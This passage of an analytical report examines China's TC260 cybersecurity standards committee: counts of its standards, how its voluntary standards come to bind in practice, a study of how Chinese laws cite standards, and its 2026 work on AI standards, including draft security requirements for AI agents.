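| Date | Published standards | Projects in development |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 389 | More than 50 discussed at that month's meeting |
| September 2025 | 405 | 121 |
| April 2026 | 417 | 84 |

The number of published standards understates the drafting work, because many new standards replace old ones. It rose by only 28 between June 2024 and April 2026, but 42 standards on the April list have numbers from 2025 or 2026. The drop from 121 projects to 84 is harder to explain, but the September figure may have included research projects, which SESEC's April list leaves out.

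Of the 84 projects on SESEC's project list, 28 were still in drafting, 13 were open for public comment, 7 were under review and 36 were at the approval stage. Those at the approval stage included the standard for embedded operating systems that Siemens had objected to seven months earlier. Some projects take far longer, such as one on the supply chains of critical infrastructure, which has a project number from 2019 and was still under review. Only one of the 84, on data links for civil drones, had the code for a mandatory standard.

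### What TC260 can issue, and how fast

TC260 drafts national standards that other bodies approve, but it also publishes documents on its own authority. The AI examples show how much the speed differs:

| Document | AI example | Who approves it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | The State Council or a body it authorizes | 18 months allowed for a newer one, on AI agents |
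| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | SAC | In drafting by June 2024, published in 2025 |
| Technical document | TC260-003, an earlier version of the same requirements | TC260 | Under five months from public draft to final text |
| Practice guide | A 2023 guide to labelling AI-generated content | TC260's secretariat | No fixed period |
| Policy framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | Second version a year after the first |

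A national standard takes effect some time after it is approved. According to SESEC, SAC released seven of TC260's recommended standards on 1 August 2025, including a security framework for AI computing platforms, and they took effect six months later.

Technical documents and practice guides need no decision from SAC. In October 2024 TC260 adopted rules for drafting and managing its practice guides (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*). The guides cover laws, policies, standards and current issues. As with home cameras, work on labelling AI-generated content began with a guide in August 2023, and the mandatory standard followed in 2025.

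TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025, with versions in Chinese and English. The framework sorts the risks of AI into categories and matches them with technical and organizational measures. It indicates which subjects the committee thinks need standards, but a laboratory couldn't test a product against it.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

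The security requirements for generative AI became binding in practice before they became a national standard. In July 2023 CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI services. The measures required providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, but did not specify what a satisfactory assessment looked like.

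TC260 filled that gap in February 2024 with TC260-003. It set measurable requirements, such as a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and instructed providers to assess their services against these requirements and submit the results when they registered. The document had no legal force of its own, but companies seeking registration had little reason to devise another method because the officials reviewing their applications already had this one.

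The national version, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025 and took effect on 1 November. SAC's approval gave the requirements a firmer status, though they remained formally voluntary. By then CAC had been able to use them as criteria for well over a year without waiting for SAC. The arrangement also lets companies and officials find out which requirements work before the national text is final.

Product approval is another way recommended standards can become binding in practice. The Cybersecurity Law requires specialized security products to meet the mandatory national standards, in this case GB 42250-2022, which the Ministry of Public Security manages. GB 42250-2022 covers security products in general, while recommended standards add the detail for particular products, such as GB/T 20281-2020 for firewalls. Together they form the technical threshold for entering the market, according to *The Reference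 to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws* (Xi and Liu, 2026). A firewall maker that wants to sell in China therefore has to meet the recommended standard as well.

Certification works similarly. A company can choose whether to seek a certificate for sending personal information abroad, but if it does, it has to meet the requirements in the recommended standard GB/T 46068-2025. Under the standard that WG5 is considering, the planned security label for home cameras would have three levels: basic, enhanced and leading. If shops or buyers come to expect the label, manufacturers will have a commercial reason to comply even where the law doesn't require it.

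Customers can make recommended standards obligatory through procurement. TC260's recommended standards cover the security of cloud services and how to assess it, and a supplier that wants government customers must pass a CAC-led review. A supplier with only private customers can more easily ignore the standards.

### How Chinese law cites standards

Citation in law is the most formal way to make a standard binding, but it is less common than the other routes might suggest. Xi Rui of Beijing Police College and Liu Jingwei of China University of Political Science and Law counted each reference to a standard in the main cybersecurity laws and regulations. They limited the study to technical security, excluding the regulation of online content.

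| Law or regulation | References to standards | How it refers to them |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | 3 | "Mandatory requirements of national standards", with no titles |
| Regulations on the security of computer information systems (1994, revised 2011) | 2 | National standards for computer rooms, with no titles |
| Regulations on critical information infrastructure (2021) | 1 | "Mandatory requirements of national standards", with no titles |
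| Measures for the classified protection of information security (2007) | 20 | 16 by title, 4 in general terms |

The first problem Xi and Liu identify is that the law cites few standards. The official 2024 list has 378 national cybersecurity standards, of which they found only one to be mandatory. They conclude that the Cybersecurity Law and the infrastructure regulations reach about 0.3 percent of the standards, compared with about 4 percent for the 2007 measures. (SESEC's figure of 389 for June 2024 is slightly higher, perhaps because the official list has an earlier cut-off date.)

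These percentages are a poor measure of legal force. Statutes have little reason to cite data formats or most of the other specifications on the list, and the percentages exclude standards that regulators apply without citing them. GB/T 45654, for example, would count as uncited, although it matters a great deal to a company registering a chatbot.

The second problem is that some general references have no corresponding standard. Xi and Liu give a mistaken example, Article 25 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers critical network devices and specialized security products. GB 40050, the mandatory standard Siemens cited in Kunming, covers the devices, but Xi and Liu found a mandatory standard only for the security products and so considered half of the article empty. They had searched the national database for "cybersecurity" and "information security", and the title of GB 40050 contains neither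 phrase. They also found no mandatory standard for network products and services in general, and that point may still hold.

The third problem is timing, for which the evidence is stronger. The 2007 measures cite the 2006 editions of standards for operating systems and database software. New editions replaced both in 2019, but nobody updated the measures, so officials who follow the measures literally still apply withdrawn standards. The measures also cite three guides that SAC did not publish as national standards until 2008, 2010 and 2012, so system operators initially had to follow texts that were not yet available in final form.

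The fourth problem is that the phrase "mandatory requirements of national standards" is vague. It made sense under rules from 2000, when a standard could contain both compulsory and optional clauses, but since 2020 every technical requirement in a mandatory standard has had to be compulsory. It is now unclear whether the phrase means whole standards or parts of them, although Xi and Liu think it must mean whole ones.

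They propose citing national standards first, sector standards second, and local and association standards only where necessary. The Cybersecurity Law would have an annex naming a small number of core mandatory standards, and ministries would keep longer lists up to date. Laws would cite a standard by name and number but without a year, so the reference would always mean the latest edition. The law would refer simply to "national standards", which would include recommended ones.

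The last two proposals would give TC260 much more power. Hundreds of its recommended standards could become legal duties, and the committee could change those duties by revising a standard, with SAC's approval but without any change to the law. That would solve the problem of outdated citations. It would also make small and foreign companies' limited access to drafting a more serious problem, because they could no longer argue that a standard was voluntary.

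### AI work in 2026

TC260 released a list of 48 proposed projects on cybersecurity and data security on 30 January, Digital Policy Alert reported. Five days later, its secretariat announced seven recommended standards that SAC had just added to its programme. Six were revisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards*.

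AI was then the subject of four of the eight plenary speeches at the first Standards Week, in Zhuhai, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). SESEC calls the new WG9's field "AI security", while Trivium China calls it "AI safety" in *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* means both, and the group's projects range from secure code generation to the protection of minors.

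One of those projects is a recommended standard for classifying AI applications and grading them by security. SESEC's project list still had it in drafting in April 2026, though WG9 had a draft for comment on its agenda in Zhuhai. The standard's importance will depend on how other rules use the grades. If CAC attaches stricter duties to the higher grades, the standard will in effect determine which companies have to meet them.

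WG9 also discussed two mandatory standards. The first concerns AI services that imitate human personalities and form relationships with users. CAC published draft measures for these services in December 2025, and TC260 was to develop the standard alongside them. Participants disagreed about how finely to classify services, how to prevent over-reliance and how users should be able to delete what a service remembers about them. CAC issued the final measures in April 2026, just after the meeting, so the drafters had to revise their text to match. WG9's leaders expected the standard to be approved in April 2027.

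The second sets basic security requirements for AI agents, which are applications that can use tools to carry out a user's instructions. It covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices and in the cloud. The requirements include agent identification, permission controls, human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature and that binding rules could slow innovation. The objection about the definition is the hardest to dismiss, because a company has to know whether a compulsory standard applies to its product.

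CAC proposed the agent standard. SAC's order of 27 June 2026 made CAC the department responsible for it and assigned the work to TC260. The named drafters are China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre. The order allows 18 months, the longest period for any of the 29 standards it covers, so the standard would be finished around the end of 2027. WG9 already had a draft almost three months before SAC approved the work.

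TC260 is one of several bodies that write AI standards. SAC's information technology committee, TC28, has an AI subcommittee, and MIIT has an AI committee for sector standards. In August 2026 an MIIT vice minister said China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026). TC260 had published six by September 2025, so other bodies probably do most of the work, even if the two counts use different criteria. The work appears to be divided by subject, with TC260 handling security, but the boundary isn't sharp. When SAMR announced in November 2026 that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards, its official named security and trustworthiness as one focus of the 29 general ones, according to Wang's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026). The other 49 concern uses such as manufacturing and smart cities.

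China's record in SC 27 is harder to establish, because SESEC's 2024 and 2025 reports don't match. In June 2024 SESEC wrote that TC260 had led the development of 59 international standards, 17 percent of everything SC 27 had published. In September 2025 it counted just over 30 accepted Chinese proposals, but more than 60 international standards that TC260 had adopted. In 2024 SESEC may have mistaken standards TC260 had adopted for standards it had led. Fifty-nine is close to the later adoption figure, both as a number and as a share of TC260's own standards. If so, the 2024 report greatly overstates China's influence in SC 27.

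Chinese experts lead some of this work. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published a China-led standard on using biometrics to authenticate people remotely through mobile devices, SESEC reported. Work on the standard began in September 2022.
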